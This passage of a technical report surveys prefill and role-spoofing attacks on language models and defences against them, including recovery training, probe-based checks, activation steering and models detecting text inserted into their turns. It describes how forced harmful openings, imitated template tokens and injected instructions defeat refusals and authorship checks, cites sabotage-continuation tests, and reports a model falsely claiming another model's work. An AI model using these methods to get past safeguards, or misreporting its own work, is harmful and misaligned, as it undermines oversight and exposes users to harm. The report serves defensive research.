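| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For three of these five models, the imitation worked about as well as a real request. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, it succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%. The researchers let the injected text through unaltered, but many real tools filter or escape such characters, so a deployed product may resist the attack better.

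The simple, correct way to identify a role is to find the most recent reserved token and read the role that follows it. In ordinary conversations, a model can also tell the role from the writing style or from anything that looks like a template. These clues are nearly always right, so training gives the model little reason to learn the correct rule. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to resist misleading layout, but misleading style still fooled it. Training against misleading style raised its accuracy on a few kinds of false layout to 36.2% at best and did not improve its accuracy on imitations of Qwen's own format.

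Their remedy relies on the serving software, which can always identify who supplied each piece of text. A probe uses the model's internal representation of each token to predict whether the token belongs to a tool's output. If the probe classifies part of a tool's message as "not a tool", the software raises an alarm. They trained the probe on conversations made of random tokens, yet it separated clean messages from injected ones almost perfectly at false-alarm rates of up to 1%.

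Asking the model who wrote a passage also worked at first. But when the researchers added an instruction to the injected text on how to answer that question, this check missed nearly every injection in one model and three-quarters in another. The probe still caught them, but it can't detect a malicious instruction that isn't written to look as if it came from someone else.

### Training models to recover

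The most direct repair for shallow alignment supplies the missing examples. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse immediately. The other half, they put the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer in the assistant's turn, with *k* drawn at random from 1 to 100, and trained the model to refuse from there. The loss for such an example is

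−ln P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ),

where r is the refusal. The model also trained on its own earlier answers to ordinary instructions, which received four times the weight, to keep its other behaviour from changing.

Retraining reduced harmful compliance from 42.1% to 2.8% after five forced tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% after 40. General quality fell slightly. A judge preferred the original model's answers to those of a reference model 51.8% of the time, and preferred the retrained model's answers to the same reference 49.5% of the time. Retraining also reduced compliance on the same requests from 36.5% to 18.4% when the attack added adversarial text to the prompt and left the assistant's turn unchanged.

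Recovery training works less well when the forced text is longer or comes later. Zhang and colleagues found that a Gemma-2-9B whose recovery training covered only the first 100 tokens refused 47–61% of requests at 500 forced tokens, depending on the test, compared with 0–1.3% for the original model. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions also removed most of the protection, cutting refusals at a depth of 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

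Lyu and colleagues also tried to cover later positions. For each training example, they placed a 50-token harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model had the strongest tendency to continue the harmful text, and trained it to refuse from there. The table shows harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B-Chat, in percent.

| Further training | Forced prefix, 25 tokens | Forced prefix, 100 tokens | Inserted into a refusal, 25 tokens | Inserted into a refusal, 100 tokens |
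|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from a forced prefix | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 points | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Recovery training at many positions nearly solved the problem of later insertions, which the prefix version had only reduced. Both kinds of training worked less well when the forced prefix was twice as long as the training passages. This suggests that a model learns to recover from the situations it was trained on, and that this ability only partly transfers to others.

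Whether recovery training increases over-refusal seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues report that it hardly changed how often Gemma-2-9B refused harmless XSTest requests (14.0% before and 12.8% after), but it made Llama 2 more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Training that isn't aimed at forced prefixes can also help, though unevenly across models. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), a more general method for making refusals robust lowered average harmful compliance across five models from 49.6% to 21.7% after 5–25 forced tokens. Three of the models stayed at or below 5.5%, so the other two must have averaged at least 46%.

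### Reopening the assistant's turn

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, reinserts the assistant header partway through an answer without changing the model's weights. The header is the template's marker that opens the assistant's turn. Refusals in the training data nearly always follow it directly, so the model's tendency to refuse may be strongest there.

The version that generates text works like this:

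1. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a copy of the answer so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The harmful text is now in an earlier turn, so the model is starting a new reply and can judge the text instead of extending it. The method needs no training, and in most well-trained models it restored refusal rates to above 95% at every depth tested. In Claude Sonnet 4, it did so after 500 forced tokens. It worked less well in models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model.

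The other version adds the header and, without generating any text, uses a simple probe on the model's internal representation there to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. The researchers trained each model's probe on 30,000 conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. Accuracy on new conversations was above 99.5%, while a probe on the last ordinary token did consistently worse. The representation at the header apparently contains information about the preceding text that is hard to read elsewhere. With this probe, refusals stayed near 100% up to 2,500 forced tokens, even in the DeepSeek model.

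Each check takes about 25 milliseconds because the software reuses the computation it has already done for the answer. Fine-tuning also weakened the probe much less than it weakened recovery training. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the refusal rate at 100 tokens was still above 99%.

On XSTest, the reported over-refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B were 6.2% with the text version and 0.4% with the probe, while the unmodified model refused 14.0%. The two lower figures include only false alarms raised by the check, not refusals the model would have given anyway. Repeating the check also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors were independent, ten checks would stop 9.6% of harmless answers and 40 checks would stop 33%.

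### Restoring the refusal signal

J-Anchor, the method of Yang and colleagues, uses activation steering to strengthen the refusal signal when a forced prefix has weakened it.

The researchers find that signal with the Jacobian lens, which translates an internal representation into the words it makes more likely later on. They use the lens to turn lists of words such as "sorry" and "illegal" into directions in the model's representation that stand for refusal and harmfulness. The software measures how many standard deviations a representation lies above the average for harmless text along each direction.

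It takes its reference scores at the assistant header, before the model reads any of the forced prefix. If neither score is high enough there, J-Anchor stays off and the model answers normally. Otherwise, each refusal direction gets a target

z* = ρ × max(z_R, z_H),

where z_R is the refusal score at the header, z_H is the harmfulness score, and ρ is a fixed multiplier of 2 or 3, depending on the model. Suppose z_R is 1.2, z_H is 0.8 and ρ is 3. The target is then 3.6. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.4 partway through the forced prefix, the software adds 3.2 standard deviations in that direction. Once the model is writing its own text, the software steps in only if the score falls below the original 1.2.

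The method therefore does more than restore refusal, since it pushes it to two or three times its original strength. Harmful compliance after a short forced opening fell to at most 5.0% across four models and three tests. After 500 forced tokens, it was at most 2.5% in three of the models, but Qwen3-8B reached 11.5% on StrongReject.

As a control, the researchers applied the same correction in random directions. In three models, harmful compliance stayed between 34.5% and 49.5% after the short opening, so the direction mattered. In Gemma 4, however, random directions lowered the rate from 82.7% to 0.3%. Disturbing this model in almost any way seems to stop harmful answers, perhaps by degrading the text, so its results are weak evidence about refusal directions in particular.

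Yang and colleagues also retested Any-Depth Alignment and found much higher over-refusal rates than its developers had. They used two judges, the classifier WildGuard and the language model DeepSeek-Flash. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless XSTest requests refused, first according to WildGuard and then according to DeepSeek-Flash.

| Model | No defence | Header, generated text | Header, probe | J-Anchor |
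|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6 / 6.8 | 40.8 / 11.6 | 8.4 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0 / 9.2 | 37.6 / 18.8 | 60.4 / 12.8 | 16.0 / 15.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0 / 4.4 | 48.0 / 20.4 | 40.8 / 4.8 | 6.4 / 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0 / 2.8 | 25.6 / 12.4 | 21.2 / 3.2 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

The text version of Any-Depth Alignment raised over-refusal in every model under both judges. The probe's over-refusal rate depends heavily on the judge: in Gemma 4, it is 60.4% under WildGuard and 12.8% under DeepSeek-Flash. In all four models, J-Anchor appears to over-refuse less than the probe under WildGuard but slightly more under DeepSeek-Flash. Without human labels for a sample of the disputed answers, we can't say which defence over-refuses less.

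Maths accuracy can be checked without judging refusals. On MATH-500, the probe lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 92% to 80%, and J-Anchor lowered it to 90%, though each sample had only 100 problems. The researchers had to train new probes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 because none were available. With the released probe for Llama 3.1, accuracy didn't change. A poorly fitted probe could explain much of the loss, but an operator with a new model would also have to train a new probe.

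### Examples in the prompt

An operator with no access to the weights or internal representations can put examples in the prompt. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared example answers that plainly refuse with ones that start by agreeing and then refuse after a word such as "however". They forced six tokens at the start of each answer.

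Examples that refuse from the start often failed, and on AdvBench they raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 73.1% to 88.8%. They give the model nothing to imitate once its own answer has started with agreement. Examples that start by agreeing and then refuse lowered Llama's rate to 4.4% and Vicuna-13B's from 90.4% to 4.6%, but Mistral-7B's only from 92.5% to 60.8%.

The researchers measured these rates by searching for refusal phrases, which exaggerates the problem in some models. A judge model gave undefended Llama-3.1-8B a rate of 22.9% instead of 73.1%. The same examples also helped much less on SORRY-Bench, where they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's rate only from 57.3% to 53.1%. On a third test, with the examples still in the prompt, combining the forced prefix with other known attacks raised the rate from 17% to between 44% and 79%.

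The examples also made most of the models refuse harmless requests more often, and larger models did no better. When a prompt is full of answers that turn into refusals, the model presumably learns to switch to refusing whether or not the request calls for it.

### Depth of testing and opponents who adapt

The repairs have faced very different amounts of forced text and very different opponents.

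| Repair | Longest forced text | Result at that length | Attempts to get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | 40 tokens in the original tests, 500 in the 2025 retest | 4.5% complied at 40; 47–61% refused at 500 | Later studies used longer text and later insertions, and both weakened it |
| Any-Depth Alignment, generated text | 2,500 tokens | Over 95% refused in most well-trained models | Prompt attacks aimed at the underlying model |
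| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 2,500 tokens | Nearly 100% refused | Prompt attacks and fine-tuning aimed at the underlying model |
| J-Anchor | 500 tokens | 0–11.5% complied | None reported |
| Examples in the prompt | 6 tokens in the main tests | 0.4–60.8% complied on AdvBench, by refusal phrases | Combined attacks, which weakened it |

Recovery training looks weakest at depth partly because it is the oldest repair and other researchers have looked for its limits. Little in the original results suggested that moving the harmful text or making it longer would matter so much. Newer methods score better at greater depth, but they were tested on forced text taken from harmful answers written by models, not on text designed to mislead the defence.

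An adaptive attacker would target the defence as well as the model. J-Anchor switches on only if a request already looks harmful at the header, so it may miss disguised requests, and its main tests used direct ones. The probe in Any-Depth Alignment has to recognise harmful text even when an attacker has written it to look harmless to the probe. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that rewrite the prompt, and the probe cut the attacks' success rate in Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. But those attacks only had to fool the model, and an attack that received feedback from the probe could do better.

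The independent retest supports the main claim about the probe. Yang and colleagues tested the probe on four models with 500 forced tokens and measured harmful compliance of 0–8.9%. Only one of the four, Llama 3.1, had appeared in the developers' main results. The text version was less reliable, with harmful compliance reaching 32.7% on one test with Qwen3-8B.

Except for those stored in the weights, these repairs also need an operator to keep them running. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, someone with a downloaded model can switch the checks off. Recovery training is stored in the weights, so it is the only one of the four approaches that protects an open model by default, but a short fine-tuning run can remove most of that protection.

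## Can a model tell that text in its turn was inserted?

Some recent models can distinguish text they wrote from text that someone inserted or edited in their turns, though not reliably, and they seldom mention it unless asked. Researchers call this ability prefill awareness. It affects how well inserted text steers a model, as well as safety tests that present a model with a prewritten record as if it were the model's own.

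### Detection and resistance

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan et al., 2026) measured detection and resistance. Detection means that the model says, when asked, that someone inserted text. Resistance means that the model returns to its usual answer after inserted text has argued for a different one.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 normally prefers text labels to colour-coded folders. The researchers began its answer with an unfinished sentence praising colour coding, which ended "in ways that text labels simply". The model completed the sentence with "cannot match", but then said it would lean towards text labels. It resisted the inserted view without mentioning that any text had been inserted.

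Detecting an insertion and steering away from it need separate measurements because either can occur alone. A model with a strong tendency toward a different output may return to it without detecting the insertion, while a model that detects the insertion may still continue in line with it.

Harmful text would be a poor test of detection, since a model might reject it for its content alone. Wang and colleagues therefore used 1,527 low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They asked each model seven paraphrases of every question and kept only those where it gave the same answer all seven times. That left 652 questions for Opus 4.5 and between 346 and 673 for the other seven models. They then inserted text in one of three places:

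- In the reasoning, they inserted an unfinished train of thought that leaned towards one option.
- In the answer, they inserted an opening of about 25 words that favoured one option.
- In an earlier turn, they inserted a complete reply that chose an option, and the user then asked for a final answer.

In the main comparison, the tested model had itself written the inserted text when instructed to argue for a given option, so the style was less likely to reveal the insertion. After the model replied, the researchers asked it whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The model could answer only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first.

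When text in its reasoning opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and resisted 48.6% of the time. Balanced accuracy is

½ × (share of inserted text flagged + share of untouched text accepted).

Opus 4.5 had no false positives, so the second share was 100%. Its score of 67.6% therefore means it flagged only 35.2% of the insertions, because (35.2 + 100) / 2 = 67.6. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, and four of the eight models did little better because they flagged almost nothing.

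| Where the text was inserted | Opus 4.5 flagged it | Flagged it but followed it | Resisted it without flagging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), but this figure compares averages, and the two can still be linked within a single model. The first row of the table implies that Opus 4.5 resisted in about 69% of the cases it flagged and about 38% of those it didn't. Noticing the insertion may have helped it resist. Resisting may also have made the insertion easier to notice, because the model was asked about it afterwards, when it could see that its reasoning favoured one option and its answer another.

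Detection depends heavily on how the model is prompted. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 detected tampered reasoning with a balanced accuracy of 72% when asked the standard question. Accuracy rose to 96% when the model could reason before answering, and fell when the question didn't mention tampering. Warning the model at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45 points. The 67.6% figure therefore underestimates what the model can do, but it is probably a fair guide to what the model does with little prompting.

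### Style and preference

To find out what triggers detection and resistance, Wang and colleagues made the inserted text support or oppose the model's preference, and had four other models rephrase it while keeping its position and arguments. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of each behaviour in the four models that could detect insertions.

| Model | Detection, opposed preference | Detection, another model's style | Resistance, opposed preference | Resistance, another model's style |
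|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 32.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 22.7 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 1.0 | 13.5 | 0.6 |

In the Claude models, style mismatches mainly affected detection, while preference mismatches mainly affected resistance. Style didn't affect Gemini 3 Flash's answers when it was asked about insertions. For Opus 4.5, a second analysis that accounted for differences between questions reduced the effect of style on resistance from 1.6 to about 1.1, which was indistinguishable from no effect.

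Imitating the model's style more closely made insertions much harder to detect. When the researchers gave whoever wrote the inserted text five of Opus 4.5's ordinary answers as examples, detection fell from 34% to 6% for insertions in the reasoning and from 35% to zero for those in the answer. Resistance also fell, but by less.

On 331 more serious questions, about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power, Opus 4.5's resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. When it objected openly, it usually attributed the problem to the question or its own earlier thinking, and almost never to someone else having written the text.

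The results for tampered reasoning are also harder to interpret because closed models such as Claude didn't accept text in their real thinking blocks, so the researchers put a visible imitation of one in the answer. When Opus 4.5 could explain its verdict, it cited unusual structure, chiefly the visible tag, in 97% of the reasoning cases it flagged. The tag probably doesn't fully explain the flags, because the paper's examples of untouched reasoning contain it too and the model rarely flagged untouched text. Still, inserting text into a real thinking block may give different results.

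When the inserted text is harmful, refusal training can also affect whether a model disowns it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced harmful openings on ten open models, then asked each model whether it had intended its reply. Where the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models still answered that the reply was intended 25.3% of the time on average. Models that disowned replies often cited safety or policy. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal from six of the models nearly eliminated the difference between their answers about forced and unforced replies, so much of the apparent recognition may be a late refusal. When asked about tampering instead of intention, three of the Qwen models almost always denied it, even for replies they had said they didn't intend.

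### How a model might recognise its own text

In May 2026, G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a form of recognition that doesn't rely on asking the model. They measured how uncertain a model was about its next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions. Each model then read all five sets of answers, and the researchers measured its average entropy on each set.

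Each of the five models had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model's writing being easier to predict would not explain this, because all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's text. This gap in entropy was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1–0.4 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) at about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, which has public checkpoints from each training stage, the base model showed no gap. Supervised fine-tuning produced a gap only for text in the assistant's turn, and later training extended it to text elsewhere.

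Lower entropy doesn't have to mean that a model represents who wrote the text. A model's own writing consists mostly of words it considered likely, and a run of expected words may be enough to make it more confident. G. and Lindsey found evidence for part of this explanation. The surprise S of a token with probability p is −ln p, the same quantity as its training loss. When a model samples its own text, average surprise equals entropy, so S − H measures how much more surprising a token was than expected. They added single tokens to fixed contexts and found that the relative change in entropy roughly followed

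ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

Suppose the entropy is 0.5 and someone inserts a token that the model gave a 5% probability. The token's surprise is 3.0, so the relative excess is (3.0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5, and the model becomes less certain about the next token. In chat format, β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chat format, β was close to zero.

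The researchers also found an internal representation of surprise in Llama-3.1-70B. Steering it higher or lower moved the model's entropy in the same direction, while steering the model's representation of its own entropy had almost no effect. The surprise signal therefore influences how confidently the model continues, but the experiments don't show that it accounts for the whole gap between a model's own text and other text.

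A chat model also seems to settle on a topic before it starts to write. Llama's chat version chose from a much narrower range of foods than its base version when asked to think of one. G. and Lindsey then forced the opening "Haggis is", which the chat model had produced when asked to describe haggis. The chat model's entropy over the next few hundred tokens was higher after the open-ended request than after the request about haggis. The same happened with all eight topics they tried, while the base model showed the opposite pattern.

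In the prefill-detection test, the researchers told Llama that there was a 50% chance that someone had written the start of its answer. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer and then give a verdict. The researchers also altered the stored attention data for the user's message, which the model uses as it writes, so that the forced opening matched the apparent request. For example, after a forced opening about haggis, they replaced the data for "Think of a food" with the data for "Describe haggis". In the five domains where forced openings reliably triggered detection, the replacement reduced the probability of the verdict "prefilled" from 0.56–0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

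Changing the data to conflict with an answer the model had freely written caused false alarms in all eight domains, though not necessarily at every timing tested. The change caused false alarms even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the analysis. This suggests that the model compares the answer with the earlier request only when it has to give a verdict.

G. and Lindsey interpret the stored data as the model's intention. A simpler reading would explain the false alarms just as well: the model detects that an answer about another food doesn't match the altered data, which describes a request for haggis. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives some independent support for the intention reading, since it found that models have a limited ability to recall their earlier internal representations and distinguish them from text they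 were given.

The verdict didn't depend on the surprise signal. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the representations of entropy and surprise, the verdict stayed the same, while the remaining part reproduced the full effect. A model can therefore react to foreign text through one mechanism and report it through another, which may help explain why Wang and colleagues found detection and resistance so loosely related. This internal evidence all comes from one older model and short, simple prompts.

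### Longer transcripts and misleading cues

A misalignment-continuation evaluation gives a model a prewritten record of an AI agent doing something seriously wrong, presents it as the model's own work and checks whether the model carries on. Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts of agent misconduct, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript shortly before a late misaligned step and asked the model for one more response. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct about 94% of the time, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models pointed out the earlier misconduct less than 10% of the time, but Opus 4.5 did so about 48% of the time.

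When asked afterwards who had written the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts. All of these denials were correct, but the test included no authentic transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this badly, because such behaviour is hard to produce on demand. The test therefore gives no false-positive rate, and a model that denied writing anything shameful, including messages it had written, would get the same score.

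Harmless transcripts allow a proper comparison because each model can supply genuine examples. The researchers used simulated chats, simulated agent tasks and coding tasks from SWE-bench. The table gives balanced accuracy, in percent, using their original question.

| Model | Coding | Chat | Other agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
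| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 51.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 74.0 | 73.0 |

No model did well on all three. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones. The same habit would look like excellent detection on misaligned transcripts. A more detailed question raised its coding score to 86.3%, so it could tell the transcripts apart to some extent.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

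The testing software also added hidden tags when it reloaded GPT-5.2's messages. The model could read these tags, but they didn't appear in the researchers' transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of insertion. Leaving the tags in, rather than removing them, shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. On coding transcripts, the shift was 8.5 points in the opposite direction, a difference of only four answers out of 47.

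To remove such differences, the researchers gave 14 models the same 198 conversations and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.80). But the tested models hadn't written the original conversations either, so they had to find a message that didn't match its neighbours rather than recognise their own text. When the researchers only asked the models to continue, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies. An earlier post, *Prefill awareness* by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also found the ability inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

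### Consequences for steering

The final answer may not follow the inserted text. In about 40% of the 596 replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging the inserted position. An operator who checks only whether the forced text is present, or whether the model objects to it, would miss these cases, so the operator has to check whether the final answer changed.

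The preference experiments suggest that insertions work best when they don't conflict with what the model would do anyway. Matching the model's style does more to make an insertion hard to detect than to make the model follow it. However, these experiments inserted opinions, not words such as "Wait" or a safety primer. A neutral cue conflicts less with what the model would otherwise do, but none of these studies measured whether models detect or override one.

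### Consequences for safety evaluations

Continuation tests assume that a misaligned model would find it hard to behave well only when the record is fake. To do so, it would have to distinguish prewritten misconduct from its own and object only to the prewritten misconduct. Prefill awareness makes this easier, so good behaviour in the test could mean that the model recognised the setup, rather than that it would correct itself after real misconduct.

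The UK AI Security Institute reports that, in its continuation tests, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. Recognising that the text was inserted could lower these rates. For example, if a model recognised 88% of the records as foreign and never continued those, an overall rate of 3% would mean that it continued a quarter of the records it took for its own.

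That calculation assumes that recognizing inserted text prevents misconduct, which no study has shown. Opus 4.5's answers to the questions about ethics and power are evidence against it, since the model resisted most of the inserted text while barely detecting it. A model may refuse to continue sabotage because it recognizes that the text was inserted, because it objects to sabotage whoever began it, or because it has noticed that it is in a test. The continuation results can't separate these explanations.

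Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to measure prefill awareness before a model's release and to report detection and resistance separately. They also recommend making inserted text more realistic in high-stakes tests, and their experiments suggest using examples of the model's ordinary writing to do so. Evaluators should also inspect the raw requests sent to the model, since a transcript viewer may hide formatting that the model receives.

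Nguyen and colleagues found that training to report insertions made most of their models more likely to comply with a harmful forced opening. They recommend using a separate safeguard to check outputs instead of relying on a model's account of what it wrote.

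## Which deployed systems still accept inserted text?

DeepSeek, Mistral and several companies that host open models still let customers force the opening of an answer. Anthropic recommended the technique in 2025, but every Claude model launched since February 2026 rejects it. The newest Claude models also restrict what customers can do with the model's reasoning. People who run open-weight models on their own machines can still use every operation this report covers.

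### How Anthropic withdrew prefills

In 2025, Anthropic told customers that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance on tasks it was handling badly. By October of that year, Anthropic supported prefills only with extended thinking turned off, so customers had to choose between a forced opening and a thinking block. Anthropic later updated its guidance to recommend that anyone who needed guaranteed JSON use structured outputs, which make the answer follow a schema supplied by the developer.

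According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, structured outputs left beta on 29 January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 launched without support for prefills on 5 February. The API returns an error if the last message in a request to Opus 4.6 or a newer model is from the assistant.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, earlier models still accept prefills, but Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only one of them that the guide listed as current in November 2026. With newer models, developers can still put assistant messages elsewhere in a conversation. They can therefore invent a complete earlier reply, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their detection tests, but they can't write the start of the final reply and have Claude finish it.

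Anthropic says that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. That explains why customers can manage without the feature, but not why Anthropic removed it. An obvious reason would be that forced openings can defeat refusals, but Anthropic doesn't cite it. A conflict with the thinking block can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 rejects prefills even though customers can turn its thinking off.

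The removal of prefilling in Claude 4.6 broke existing software. The developer ProAndMax, in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, complained that there had been no deprecation period and published a wrapper that turns each prefill into a system-prompt instruction. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes another fix, for a framework that builds AI agents. The fix adds a user message whenever a conversation would end with the assistant's turn. Both fixes prevent the error, but Claude then writes a new reply instead of continuing the supplied text.

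### What the replacements lose

The first five rows of the table cover the old uses of prefills that Anthropic lists. The last two cover controls that Anthropic has removed from newer models.

| Old method | Anthropic's replacement | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Force JSON or a category label | Structured outputs, or a tool that accepts only the permitted labels | Control over openings that a schema can't describe |
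| Skip the introduction | A system-prompt instruction, with software to remove any introduction that remains | Certainty about the first words |
| Avoid a needless refusal | Clearer wording in the user's message | The ability to start the answer anyway |
| Resume an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the ending and asks Claude to go on | An exact join |
| Repeat a reminder in a long conversation | The reminder in the user's turn, or supplied by a tool | A reminder that Claude reads as its own words |
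| Force a tool call | An instruction to use the tool, with a strict schema for its inputs | Certainty that Claude will call it |
| Cap reasoning at a number of tokens | An effort level and a limit on total output | A separate limit for reasoning |

A schema works better than an inserted opening brace for producing JSON, but it is less useful for role-play, where the inserted opening set a voice as well as a format.

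Anthropic suggests first asking for the format in the prompt and retrying if the answer doesn't match it. If 2% of answers fail and the failures are independent, one retry lowers the failure rate to 0.04%. In practice, a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, and each retry requires another call.

To resume an unfinished answer, Claude now reads the first part as a quotation in the user's message and continues it in a new turn. It may repeat a few words or change the phrasing, and the developer's software has to join the two parts.

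The reasoning cap has the least satisfactory substitute. Anthropic deprecated thinking-token budgets on the Claude 4.6 models, and models from 4.7 onwards reject them. The remaining hard limit covers thinking and answer together, so a model that thinks for too long may run out of tokens before it answers. Customers can't use budget forcing to prevent this, but a lower effort level makes it less likely.

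Anthropic also rejects any temperature other than the default on Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, so customers have lost some control over how the decoder picks tokens.

### Compulsory thinking and optional tools

Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists two further restrictions, which also apply to Claude Fable 5.1. Customers can't turn thinking off or force the model to use a tool. A tool is a program that the model calls by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format. Forcing a call is much like forcing a prefix because both determine how the answer begins.

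Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* illustrates the change with a tool that records summaries. On Fable 5, the request required Claude to call the tool. On Fable 5.1, the developer instead adds "Call the record_summary tool with your result" to the user's message and marks the tool's schema as strict. Claude may still reply in ordinary text, but if it calls the tool, the inputs will match the schema.

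DeepSeek similarly lets customers force a tool call only with thinking turned off, according to its *Chat Completions API*. SiliconFlow, which hosts open models, accepts prefixes for models that don't reason and for Qwen3 with reasoning off, but not for DeepSeek-R1. These companies may make customers choose between forced text and reasoning because a forced start to the answer leaves no room for reasoning before it, though none of them gives this reason.

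### Why Anthropic protects thinking blocks

Claude's API returns each thinking block encrypted, and the customer's software sends the block back with the next message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. On Opus 5, Anthropic already rejected blocks that a customer had edited, reordered or partly removed. A newer check covers everything before the block, including the system prompt, the tools and the earlier messages.

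Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the purpose is to stop people from distilling Claude's outputs into other models without permission. A user could change the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic says distillers often use thousands of fake accounts, and that the models they train can gain Claude's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse. It accepts that people also edit conversations for legitimate reasons, but gives no figures for either kind of use.

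The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. The check also covers customers who use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the earlier text has changed, the request fails unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. In that case, Claude answers without the reasoning in those blocks, which can use many more tokens.

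Blocks are also tied to a model and, in some cases, an account. Anthropic lets only Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 read reasoning from Opus 5.5. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked one. Anthropic says the account restriction protects private information in leaked transcripts and stops distillers from moving transcripts to a new account after a ban.

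These checks interfere with software that shortens old messages, changes tools or inserts reminders partway through a conversation. Anthropic still lets developers insert text mid-conversation by adding system messages, including a type that lasts for one turn. Claude treats these messages as instructions from the operator, not as part of its own reasoning.

By contrast, DeepSeek's documentation for an older reasoning model, still online in April 2026, said that the company gave customers access to the reasoning so that they could "view, display, and distill it".

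### What other providers allow

Of the commercial services compared here, DeepSeek gives customers the most direct control. In an example from DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the user asks for a sorting program and the developer starts the answer with the marker that opens a block of Python code. The developer also sets the closing marker as a stop sequence, a string that ends the output when the model writes it, so the response contains only code. A second beta field lets the customer supply reasoning to go before the forced answer. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether the model can add to that reasoning or must go straight to the answer.

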